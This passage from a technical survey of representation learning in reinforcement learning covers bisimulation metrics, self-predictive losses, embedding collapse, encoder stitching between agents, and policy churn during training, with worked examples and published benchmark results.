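Here $z$ is a latent state, $r$ is a reward, and $\hat p$ is a learned model that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. The first term is the current distance, and the other two add up to the target, which is the distance that the metric's equation requires. The bars mark a stop-gradient. Training treats those latent states as constants, so each update moves the current distance towards the target, not the reverse. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians.

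The latent distances would equal $d^\pi$ if the loss were zero for every pair and used exact averages instead of samples and the ordinary Wasserstein distance instead of $W_2$. $d^\pi$ is the metric for one policy and is weaker than bisimulation.

This matters for the paper's main guarantee. Suppose we merge states whose latent states are close, with $\epsilon$ as the tolerance. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues state that the optimal value in the merged MDP then differs from the true one by at most

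$$\frac{2\epsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)},$$

where $c$ is the weight on future differences and $\mathcal{L}$ is the largest error in any latent distance. A bound of this form holds for the full metric, which compares every action. It can fail for the one-policy metric, even if the policy is optimal. For the earlier pair of states that need opposite actions to get a reward of 10, $\epsilon$ and $\mathcal{L}$ can both be zero, but after a merge with equal weights each action is worth only 5.

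The metric also provably converges to that of an optimal policy if the policy keeps improving throughout training. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, object that this assumes too much, because the policy acts on the encoder's output and a bad encoder can stop it from improving.

A further problem is that the one-policy metric ignores irrelevant detail only if the policy does. Suppose a state offers a reward of 9 now or 10 on the next step, which are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that takes the first option against a dark background and the second against a light one is still optimal. The two views of this state differ only in the background, but the distance between them is $9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$.

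Sampling adds another error. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1, and the episode then ends. Two views of this state should be at distance zero, but the sampled difference $|r_i - r_j|$ equals 1 half of the time, so the loss pushes them toward a distance of 0.5. The stored samples also come from older policies, while the metric is defined for the current one.

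DBC still did well in its first tests. In a simulated highway drive, it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm with no separate loss for the representation.

### Predicting the reward and the next latent state

The other approach never computes a distance between two states. It trains the encoder so that the latent state and the action are enough to predict the reward and the next latent state. For a step from observation $x$ to $x'$, the loss used by a method called DeepMDP is

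$$\bigl(\hat r(\phi(x),a) - r\bigr)^2 \;-\; \log \hat p\bigl(\bar\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\bigr),$$

where $\hat r$ is a learned reward model and the bar again marks a stop-gradient. The second term is the self-prediction loss, since the encoder's output has to predict the encoder's own next output. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, show that many methods which look unrelated share this idea, and name it self-predictive abstraction.

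If both predictions are exact for every observation and action, the encoder passes the model test and so gives a bisimulation. This loss targets a stronger condition than DBC's because it covers each action separately instead of averaging over a policy.

In the running example, suppose an encoder gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same latent state. Action a gives 10 in one and 2 in the other, so if the agent takes it equally often in both, the best prediction is 6 and the mean squared error is 16. Training can remove this error only by separating the states. But if the agent always takes b in both states, both rewards are 0 and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

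The self-prediction term isn't sufficient without the reward term. An encoder that gives every observation the same output predicts its own next output perfectly. The stop-gradient makes training less likely to produce such an encoder, because the encoder can't lower the loss just by moving the target closer to the prediction, but a constant encoder still minimises the loss. A low self-prediction loss may therefore mean that the encoder has kept everything relevant or very little.

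### Collapse and explosion

The same thing can happen to a metric-based encoder, and here one can calculate when. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the distance between any two states under the one-policy metric is at most

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{i,j}\,|r^\pi_i - r^\pi_j|,$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are the weights on rewards and transitions. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, this is ten times the largest difference in reward. If the policy never reaches a reward, the largest distance is zero and the encoder should map every observation to one point. This is embedding collapse.

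A collapsed encoder fits its target with zero loss because the metric is zero everywhere. But the agent must then act the same way in every state, which makes it less likely to find the reward that would separate them.

When rewards are rare, the average distance between states is small. For deterministic transitions, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that it is $c_R/(1-c_T)$ times the average difference in reward. If one visited state in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, two random states differ in reward about 0.2% of the time. The average distance is then 0.02, although the largest possible distance is 10.

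The opposite failure is embedding explosion. The target for each distance depends on the learned model's predictions, and nothing in DBC's loss keeps these within the range of the actual latent states. Suppose the predictions are 20% further apart than the latent states they start from, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each round of updates then multiplies distances by about $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ and adds the reward difference, so the distances grow without limit. The proof that the metric exists rules this out by assuming that predictions stay inside the state space.

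Explosion has a simple remedy, since the largest correct distance is known in advance. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong confine latent states and predictions to a ball of that diameter. Against collapse they use two additions:

- An intrinsic reward pays the agent for reaching states that its model predicted badly, so that rewards differ even before the agent finds a real one.
- An inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to make the agent's last action recoverable from two successive latent states.

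They tested these on a pole-balancing task with the range of rewarded angles cut to 1% of its usual size. DBC did poorly, while the version with the ball did about as well as SAC. When they added irrelevant noise to the observations, SAC failed too, but the full method still solved the task. On a noisy version of Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the scores of every method without the intrinsic reward stayed near zero.

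Both additions also change the encoder's objective. With an intrinsic reward, the metric compares states by a reward that differs from the task's, at least until the agent's predictions improve and the bonus fades. The inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep information about anything the agent can control, whether or not it affects the reward. This makes the representation larger than necessary, but keeping extra information is safer than discarding information the agent needs.

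Researchers are still trying to prevent collapse. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the observed reward difference with the difference between two random draws from a learned reward model, and keep the model's variance above a minimum. They prove that expected distances then stay above zero even where all rewards are zero. But if the model has learned that rewards are zero, the draws differ only by noise. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ for every pair of states, including bisimilar pairs. The theorem therefore rules out collapse to a point but does not show that the encoder separates the right states.

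### A revised metric

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in the one-policy metric itself. The metric averages rewards over actions before comparing them, and it fixes in advance the relative weight of present and future differences.

Their example of the first fault has two states. In $s_1$ the policy chooses equally between $a_0$, which gives a reward of 0, and $a_1$, which gives 1. In $s_2$ it chooses equally between $a_0$, which again gives 0, and $a_2$, which gives 1. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, and the original metric, which compares these averages, puts them at distance zero although the policy acts differently in them. The revised metric averages the absolute difference in reward over all pairings of an action from $s_1$ with an action from $s_2$. The rewards differ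 by 1 in half of the pairings, so the reward gap is 0.5.

To do this, the method measures distances between state-action pairs:

$$G\bigl((s,a),(t,b)\bigr) = |r(s,a) - r(t,b)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s',t')\bigr],$$

where $U$, the distance between two states, is the average of $G$ over the policy's actions in both. This also suits training better than DBC's loss, because a stored step contains one particular action and its reward. The cost is that a state in which the policy acts at random can have a positive distance from itself. In the example, $s_1$ compared with another view of $s_1$ also has a reward gap of 0.5. The revision therefore separates more states than the old metric, including some that a good representation would merge.

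The second change replaces $\gamma$ with a weight $c$ that adapts during training, and gives rewards the weight $1-c$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that differences in value under the policy are at most $U$, but only for the version with $\gamma$. For the ordinary one-policy metric, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong calculated the term that a lower weight on the future adds to the bound. At a discount of 0.9 and $c = 0.5$, where training starts, the extra term is 16, which alone exceeds the largest possible difference in value, 10.

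The results are better than the theory would suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added two metric-based methods, MICo and SimSR, to a learning algorithm called DrQ-v2 and ran them on nine simulated robot tasks. Adding either method in its original form made the agent worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks. With the revised metric, MICo did better than plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and SimSR did better on all nine. On one reaching task, the revision raised SimSR's return from 95 to 857 out of 1,000. Each task had only three runs, but the pattern is consistent.

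### How much of the improvement comes from the metric

DBC and its successors combine a metric loss with other losses and network designs, so we can't tell from a high return which part helped. To separate these effects, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares five metric-learning methods (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two baselines that use no metric, SAC and DeepMDP. DBC-normed is DBC with the ball, but without the two additions meant to prevent collapse. The tests covered 370 combinations of task and noise, using 20 tasks with lists of sensor readings and 14 with images.

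In all of them, the observation determines a task-relevant state and some noise, and the noise affects neither the reward nor the relevant state. A perfect encoder would keep the first and drop the second. The noise took several forms:

- Random numbers appended to the sensor readings, in varying amounts and strengths.
- The same random numbers, but mixed with the readings by a fixed invertible matrix.
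- Photographs or videos behind the robot, in grey or in colour.
- Random pixel noise behind the robot, drawn afresh at every step.

Grey videos, the main test in earlier papers, were hardly more difficult than a plain background. Pixel noise was the hardest image setting. Mixing by a matrix also caused large drops in performance as the noise grew stronger, even though it can be undone exactly, which shows the earlier point about one-to-one recodings on a larger scale.

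SimSR did best on most of the sensor tasks and RAP on most of the image tasks, while DBC came last overall. Luo and colleagues then studied six sensor tasks more closely, adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the encoder's output. The table gives each method's average return over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000, calculated from their results for each task.

| Method | Losses added to SAC | Return without layer normalisation | Return with it |
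|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | Reward prediction, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Metric, reward prediction, self-prediction | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Metric, reward prediction, self-prediction | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Metric, reward prediction, self-prediction | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Metric, self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

SimSR rescales its latent states to unit length, and DeepMDP does just as well without a metric once it has a similar step. SimSR therefore looks like a clear success for metric learning only when the methods are compared without layer normalisation. Removing the self-prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR made it much worse. MICo, the only method that adds a metric loss and nothing else, does slightly worse than SAC when both have layer normalisation. DBC is essentially DeepMDP plus a metric loss, and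 it gets less than half of DeepMDP's return.

So on these tasks the metric accounts for little or none of the gain. I put less weight on the exact ranking, because most of the settings came from earlier work on images and may not suit every method here. The metric may contribute more on the image tasks, where RAP did best, although RAP also uses both prediction losses.

To look at the encoder directly, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder on the metric loss alone. A SAC agent with its own encoder collected the data, so the second encoder had no influence on behaviour. They scored it by a denoising factor,

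$$\frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}},$$

where Pos is the average latent distance between two observations that differ only in noise, and Neg is the average distance between two random observations. If noise moves the latent state by 1 on average and random pairs are 3 apart, the factor is 0.5.

The metric losses filtered out some noise, but less than self-prediction did on its own. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise the score. This setting doesn't measure return, because no agent acts on the second encoder. The score also measures only whether an encoder ignores noise, which is half of what bisimulation requires. An encoder that sorts all states into two groups and ignores the noise gets a perfect 1, even if it merges states that need different actions.

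### An adversary with access to the full history

A plain self-prediction loss can't tell an encoder that has kept everything relevant from one whose output is merely easy to predict. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, address this with a method called VIBES. It trains a second predictor, the adversary, which receives the full history of observations and actions as well as the earlier latent states. Training maximises

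$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \Bigl[\log \hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) - \log \hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t \mid \text{history}) + \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\Bigr].$$

The first two terms compare the predictors. If the adversary predicts the next latent state better, the history contains information about it that the current latent state lacks.

Suppose the delivery robot's encoder merges the depot with the finished state, which give the same immediate rewards. From the merged state, the robot next enters a corridor or stays finished. If both are equally common, the ordinary model gives each outcome probability 0.5. The adversary's input includes the history, which shows whether the robot has delivered its parcel, so it gives the correct outcome probability 1. The gap is one bit, and the encoder can close it by separating the two states.

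Freed and colleagues prove that if some encoder and model can make both predictions exact, then every global maximum of this objective gives a bisimulation on histories. The proof also requires an optimal adversary and data that cover all histories and actions.

Their own encoder can't meet the first condition. It outputs a vector of length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so any history can produce any latent state, however unlikely. The latent state could then predict the reward exactly only if all histories gave the same reward. The practical effect may be small. If two histories have outputs 0.1 apart, the noise moves one past the midpoint about three times in ten million.

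For this case, a second theorem shows that the objective equals a constant minus two non-negative quantities, the error of the learned models and the sufficiency violation $\Delta$. The sufficiency violation is the information that the history adds about the next latent state and the reward beyond what the current latent state provides. If the models are flexible enough, maximising the objective is the same as minimising $\Delta$.

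The implementation differs slightly from this. It multiplies the dynamics and adversary terms by 0.01 and the reward term by 1, so when an encoder can't satisfy both, training favours the reward. It also updates the adversary only once per step instead of training it to its optimum.

Neither theorem shows that the encoder discards anything. An encoder that preserves the full history has $\Delta = 0$, just as the abstraction that merges nothing passes every exact test. The added noise encourages merging by limiting how much information a latent state can carry, but the theory doesn't cover this effect.

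Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which the background, the robot's colours and the camera angle all change during an episode. The background videos in the tests were new to the agent. Average returns after 500,000 steps were:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method | 599 ± 58 |
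| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The adversary adds 95 points. The version without it, which relies on ordinary self-prediction and reward prediction, already matches the best earlier method. That agrees with Luo and colleagues' findings on self-prediction. The gain was uneven. On one walking task, VIBES scored 574, while a method without bisimulation scored 744.

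In Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm works in front of photographed rooms. VIBES scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap, compared with 607 and 851 for DreamerV3. Neither difference was statistically significant with six runs each. VIBES used 3.3 million parameters and DreamerV3 used 10.5 million. Without the adversary, VIBES's score on the tap fell to 365 because two of the six runs failed to learn the task.

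For each image in the cube task, Freed and colleagues also found the five nearest latent states from other episodes. With VIBES, 8% of these came from the same room as the original image, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the room entirely would score about 1%, so VIBES had removed most but not all of the background. DreamerV3 kept far more of it, yet had the higher average return. A good return is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is close to a bisimulation, because a representation full of irrelevant detail can still support a good policy.

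### What a theorem about the optimum leaves open

Each of these theorems assumes that training has achieved zero loss on all pairs, exact predictions, or a global maximum of the objective. In practice, training falls short of these conditions because it runs for a limited number of updates on data that omits some states. To rely on a particular network, an engineer needs a bound that holds for the errors that network makes.

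The closest result is one by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. Suppose we group observations whose latent states are at most $2\hat\epsilon$ apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and matching weights in the metric, the values of the current policy in the grouped model are off by at most

$$20\,\hat\epsilon + 10\,\mathcal{E}_\phi + 200\,\mathcal{E}_r + 180\,\mathcal{E}_p.$$

$\mathcal{E}_\phi$ is the error in the latent distances, $\mathcal{E}_r$ the error in predicted rewards and $\mathcal{E}_p$ the error in predicted transitions. The bound applies to an imperfect network, but $\hat\epsilon$ is the only term in it that an engineer can choose or measure. The three errors are worst cases over all states, and calculating $\mathcal{E}_p$ requires the true dynamics and the true metric. A reward error of 0.05 in a single state is enough to make the bound uninformative. The bound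 also covers only the values of one policy, so it doesn't limit the loss from re-planning.

Test data can't fill this gap without further assumptions, because they measure average error. If a kind of state accounts for one in 10,000 visits, a test on 1,000 independent samples will miss it about 90% of the time. A change of policy can then make such states common, as in the running example, when re-planning sent the agent to $s_2$.

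VIBES replaces the worst case with an average, but this doesn't yet give a usable bound either. Freed and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate $\Delta$ directly, since that requires an exact adversary and knowledge of the rewards' randomness, which is unknown. They also have no theorem that converts $\Delta$ into lost value, and the existing results that might help assume a limit on the worst error. So there is still no general way to compute a useful upper limit on the value an agent loses by acting on a given trained encoder's output. The encoder is also trained for one reward, so even a good result on the original task would not apply to a new one.

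## Changing the representation while the agent is running

A running agent has a policy, usually some stored values, and sometimes a model of its environment, all defined in terms of its current states. An engineer who changes those states has to carry over, translate or recompute the policy and any stored values or model.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) distinguishes a fixed abstraction, which groups states once, from an adaptive one, which can change during the computation, for instance between one estimate of the value function and the next. A planner with an adaptive abstraction calculates new values after every change anyway. For an agent whose policy took days to train, starting again is slow, so it matters how much of what it learned remains valid without retraining.

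### What carries over after each kind of change

A one-to-one recoding preserves everything if the engineer composes each part of the agent with the inverse map. Suppose $f$ turns the old names of states into new ones. Then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(f^{-1}(x)), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(x,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(f^{-1}(x),a)$$

give the same actions and values as before. In a neural network, if the new encoder's output is the old output times an invertible matrix $M$, multiplying the controller's first layer of weights by $M^{-1}$ cancels the change exactly.

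The agent then behaves as before but may learn differently. Suppose the new encoder's outputs are ten times as large, and the engineer divides the controller's first weights by ten to compensate. Plain gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to its input, so the steps are now ten times as large, while the weights are a tenth of their old size. Relative to their size, the weights change 100 times as fast, and a learning rate that used to work may make training diverge.

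After a split, the old policy behaves as before and earns the same return. But the agent's stored values may be wrong, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ both inherit the single entry of the merged state $m$. The Q-learner that settled on b in the running example valued $m$ at about 2. Before the split, exploration could not correct its choice, because a visit to $s_1$ raised the estimates for both actions in $s_0$. After the split, such a visit raises only the estimate for a. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent switches to a after seven exploratory visits in which it also takes a in $s_1$, and then earns 9. If it never explores, it keeps earning 2.8.

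A policy can be kept after states are merged only if it chose the same action, or the same action probabilities, in every state of each merged class. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, study agents that pass a policy from a "teacher" to a "student" that observes less. In their Corners task, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners, picked at random. Only the teacher can see which corner is the target, so for the student four states are merged into one. The teacher's policy of going straight to the target doesn't choose the same action in all four. A student trained to imitate it reached the target in 24% of episodes, about as often as if it had picked a corner at random.

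The remedy is to look for a good policy among those that are constant on the merged classes. Mammadov and his co-authors train the teacher on a representation that leaves out the target, and its student then succeeds in every episode. The merge still lowers the best possible average return from 0.96 to 0.84, because each move subtracts 0.01 and reaching the target adds 1. An agent that knows the target needs four moves, while one that has to tour the corners needs 4, 12, 20 or 28, which is 16 on average. The success rate doesn't show this loss because it counts any arrival within 60 steps.

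If no map between the old and new states is known, none of these rules applies until somebody has estimated one.

### Re-planning on a finer representation can be worse

Splitting a state can lower the value of the policy a planner finds, even though it can't lower the value of the best policy the agent could express.

Merging all three states of the running example into one, with equal weights, gives action a an average reward of $(0+10+2)/3 = 4$ and action b an average reward of $(1+0+0)/3 = 1/3$. After either action, the episode continues with probability 1/3, because only $s_0$ leads to another state. The planner therefore chooses a everywhere, which happens to be the optimal policy. An engineer might then refine the representation by giving $s_0$ its own state, and later separate $s_1$ from $s_2$.

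| Abstract states | Planner's value of a in $s_0$ | Planner's value of b in $s_0$ | Choice in $s_0$ | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{s_0, s_1, s_2\}$ | 5.7 | 2.0 | a | 9 |
| $\{s_0\}, \{s_1, s_2\}$ | 5.4 | 6.4 | b | 2.8 |
| $\{s_0\}, \{s_1\}, \{s_2\}$ | 9 | 2.8 | a | 9 |

With a single abstract state, the planner had no information about where the two actions lead. It correctly chose a in $s_0$, but only because a has high rewards in the other two states. Once $s_0$ has its own rewards of 0 and 1, the planner no longer has that reason to choose a, and it still has no information about where the actions lead.

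This also happens if the weights are visit frequencies. $s_0$ then accounts for half of all steps under any policy, so on the single merged state a has an average reward of at least 1 and b has 0.5. But the order of the splits matters. Splitting off $s_1$ or $s_2$ first, instead of $s_0$, separates the two states whose values differ, and with equal weights the planner keeps choosing a and earns 9 throughout.

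In games with several players, a finer abstraction can also lead to a worse strategy. The same can happen to a single agent whose planner treats abstract states as Markov, although researchers who study multiplayer games often say it can't happen in single-agent problems. They are right about an agent that searches directly among its lifted policies, because splitting an abstract state only adds to those policies.

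A rule for choosing splits should therefore look at values as well as actions. *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (2014) describes a rule that looks at actions, called policy-based refinement. A state variable stays detailed where it changes the best action, and the planner may drop it elsewhere. The planner doesn't know the optimal policy, so it compares its current choices in regions where the variable is already detailed, and if they differ there, it enlarges the region. This is a sensible way to find distinctions that the policy needs. But it gives no reason to separate $s_1$ from $s_2$, where the best action is the same, and so it has the weakness of the action-only test. (The planner in that work also has other methods of refinement.)

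Re-planning by trial and error adds another difficulty. Abel proves that the same algorithm can learn differently in the abstract MDP than in the ground MDP with states seen through $\phi$. His example uses a three-state chain, a discount of 0.95 and R-Max, an algorithm that explores by assuming that rarely tried actions give the maximum reward. The abstraction merges states with similar $Q^*$, so planning with it would lose little value. But R-Max makes an unlimited number of mistakes, because it comes to prefer an action that loops for a reward of 0.001. In 50 runs of 250 steps each, it didn't come close to a near-optimal policy. This is consistent with Kandemir and Çelikok's guarantee for learning on abstract states, which depends on how similar the merged states' rewards and transitions are, not on their $Q^*$.

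### Estimating a map from paired observations

Separately trained networks have different latent spaces, so an engineer can't simply connect the encoder of one to the controller of another. Researchers call such a connection stitching. Stitching would be useful if, for example, a driving agent trained on green grass had to drive on red grass, and another agent's encoder had already been trained on red grass.

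*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) and a follow-up, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (March 2025), test two ways of doing this. Both rely on anchors, which are pairs of observations that show the same situation as each encoder would see it, such as the same bend with green grass and with red grass. The anchors came from replaying the same actions in both versions of a simulator with the same random seed, or from recolouring the images.

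The follow-up's method, SAPS, works in three steps:

1. Feed each anchor to its own encoder, which gives two lists of matching vectors.
2. Fit an affine map $\tau(x) = Rx + b$ that takes the vectors in one list as close as possible to those in the other.
3. Run each new observation through the new encoder, then through $\tau$, then through the old controller.

If each latent state is a single number, two anchor pairs are enough to fit $\tau$. If the new encoder gives 1 and 3 for the two anchors and the old one gives 7 and 11, then $\tau(x) = 2x + 5$, and SAPS would translate an output of 2 into 9. If the old encoder would have given 8.5, the controller's input is off by 0.5. With $d$ numbers per latent state, $R$ and $b$ contain $d^2 + d$ unknowns and each anchor pair supplies $d$ equations, so a unique fit needs at least $d+1$ pairs, but neither network needs further training.

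R3L instead replaces each latent state with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' latent states. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating or rescaling a whole latent space leaves the list unchanged. Two encoders whose latent spaces differ only in this way therefore give identical lists. An ordinary controller can't use such a list as input, so R3L has to train its controllers on them from the start. During that training, every update to the encoder also moves the anchors. Ricciardi and his co-authors deal with this by using a moving average of the anchors' latent states with a weight of 0.999. (As printed, their formula gives this weight to the newest values, which would hardly slow the movement, so the two weights have presumably changed places.)

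Both methods ran on CarRacing, a simulation seen from above in which a car has to drive round a random track. The agents differed in grass colour, camera distance and task. The tasks included driving a slow car, driving with the car's commands in a scrambled order, and driving without the "do nothing" action. The table gives the average of the published scores for each task. The naive method connects the encoder to the controller without translation.

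| Task of the controller | Naive | R3L | SAPS | Ordinary agent, no stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88 | 738 | 794 | 852 |
| Slow car | 69 | 403 | 774 | 996 |
| Scrambled commands | 183 | 742 | 814 | 879 |
| No "do nothing" | 240 | 786 | 767 | 889 |

The agents are nearly useless without a translation and recover most of the ordinary score with one. The loss is still larger than the follow-up might suggest when it calls its results "comparable" to ordinary training. SAPS loses about a fifth of the score with the slow car, where its results also vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 319. R3L was already weak on that task before any stitching, since an agent trained on its similarity lists scored only 624 with its own encoder. Both methods also did worse with an encoder trained on the distant camera, where SAPS scored 712 to 727 on the standard task and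 R3L scored 527 to 605.

Stitching can save a lot of training time. Ricciardi and colleagues estimate that training a separate agent for each of the 16 combinations of four views and four tasks would take 52 hours. Training four agents that together cover every view and every task takes 13 hours, and stitching provides agents for the other 12 combinations.

SAPS did poorly on the second test, LunarLander. Ordinary agents scored 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one. Agents stitched with SAPS scored between 8 and 52, far better than the naive method's −390 to −444 but too low for reliable landing. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, SAPS scored −204 and −242, barely above the naive method. R3L has no scores because the researchers couldn't train an agent with it. The researchers say the SAPS scores are low because landing is sensitive to small errors in the latent state.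 They also say that a few very poor agents pull the average down, but the standard deviations in the white and red tests are only 44 to 61, which suggests that most of the stitched agents fell well short of 200.

Comparing latent states directly would not have predicted the failure. In both environments, alignment raised the average cosine similarity between latent states for matching observations from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. But unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart, and at 0.92 they are 0.4 apart. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the controller and the task. A car that drifts slightly can steer back on the next step, but a hard landing ends the episode.

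Anchors are the other weak point. If the environment is random, replaying the same actions doesn't produce matching observations. The researchers also collect anchors with a trained agent and assume that it visits a good sample of situations. A successful agent rarely visits the situations that follow a mistake, so the map may be least accurate when the agent needs to recover from one.

An alternative is to align encoder outputs before training the controller. *UniLatent* (2026) does this for a policy that moves from one robot to another. It freezes the new robot's encoder and trains the old robot's encoder to give the same output on paired images. It then trains the policy on the old robot's data, in the latent space where the policy will later run. *BIFROST* (2026) trains one encoder on paired data from simulation and deployment, freezes it, and then trains a policy on its output. In both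 cases, any remaining mismatch between paired observations still reaches the policy, but the latent space stays fixed while the policy learns.

### How fast a policy changes during ordinary training

While a network is still learning, each update changes the encoder and the controller, and the policy changes with them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly the policy changes in two DQN-type agents, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, trained on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the action with the highest estimate in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other, although each of the first agent's updates used only 32 recorded steps.

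More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it would take to change an agent's preferred action in 10% of states. Their median answer was 1,000, but the true figure was about one. At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

An agent's policy can keep changing after its return has stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably optimal, each update still changed the action it chose in about 5% of states. The return can stay the same despite these changes if many of them are between actions of nearly equal value. Consistent with this explanation, there were substantially fewer changes when the agent used a learning rule that widens the gaps between action values.

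To find the cause of the churn, Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents and continued training with one thing held fixed at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution and when they replaced the network's shifting targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze the deeper layers and trained just a linear function of their output. So a large part of the churn comes from training the representation.

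Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula that explains how an update on one state changes the estimate for another. If the update corrects an error $\delta$ in the value of $(s,a)$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the value of a different pair $(\bar s, \bar a)$ changes by about

$$\alpha\,\delta\; \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a),$$

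where the gradients show how each value depends on the network's weights $\theta$. In a table, two entries share no weights, so the product is zero. For a linear controller on a frozen encoder, and the same action in both states, it is the inner product of their latent states. If these have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, correcting an error of 8 in one state at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the other's value by 0.4. A network thus partly merges any two states whose latent vectors overlap, even if it can tell them apart.

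These side effects can compound, because a change in values alters which action looks best, which in turn alters the target values for the next update.

### Penalising changes in the output

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on states outside the current batch. For values, it draws a separate random batch of recorded steps and penalises the average squared difference between the network's current estimates and those from before its latest update. It applies a similar penalty to changes in the policy's action probabilities.

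CHAIN reduced churn in every setting tested and usually raised returns. The gains were especially large for big networks. On a simulated four-legged robot, with layers four times as wide as usual, the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) achieved a return of about 3,000 without CHAIN's penalty and about 4,900 with it. In six maze tasks where agents learned from fixed datasets, applying the penalty to the policy raised the average score in five and lowered it in one.

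Reducing churn might not help, because Schaul and colleagues found that churn is useful for exploration. Their agents learned well in many games without deliberately random actions, since the changing policy varied their behaviour. When the researchers removed both the random actions and the churn in the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. But an agent kept most of the benefit when they updated its acting network only about once every 1,000 training steps. An agent therefore seems to need some change in its policy, but much less than training produces.

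Another approach is to delay changing the policy until the value estimates have settled. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes how PPO can fail without this delay in a small gridworld with four rooms. PPO acted on early, inaccurate values, and its policy deteriorated in rarely visited regions. The agent then avoided those regions, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the error. The running example has the same problem, since the agent's ordinary experience in $s_2$ contained no sign of its mistake. With the delay, a version of the algorithm reached the optimal policy.

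RAIL, the method from the Corners task, applies an output penalty to a representation that changes during training. It alternates between two phases. In one, it holds the policy network fixed and trains the teacher's and student's encoders to agree. In the other, it holds the encoders fixed and trains the policy. The danger is that the encoder phase changes what the fixed policy network receives, and so changes the agent's behaviour. RAIL therefore compares the policy's outputs $u_i$ on each recorded observation with the outputs $u_{\text{old},i}$ it gave before the phase began, and minimises

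$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{u_{\text{old},i}^{\top}\,u_i}{\lVert u_{\text{old},i}\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert}$$

for the teacher and the student.

The penalty's benefit depended on the task. In TunnelVision, another gridworld, removing the penalty cut the student's success rate from 100% to 53% and the teacher's from 100% to 55%. Removing it made no difference in Corners and little in CollectHealth (98% against 95%). In a simulated running task, the student's return fell from 2,510 to 2,343. The gap between teacher and student stayed small in all four tasks, so the penalty mainly helps the policy to learn, and other parts of the method make the policy transferable. One of these is the rule that policy training must not change the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues dropped that rule, the teacher still did well, but the student's success rate fell to 28% in Corners and 18% in TunnelVision.

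The penalty is only a rough measure of how much behaviour changes. When actions are discrete, the network converts its output scores into probabilities. Doubling the scores from (1, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but raises the first action's probability from 73% to 88%. Adding 1 to both scores, from (1, 0) to (2, 1), leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the similarity to 0.89. Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the final policy depends only on what the student can observe.

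### Why freezing the encoder isn't enough

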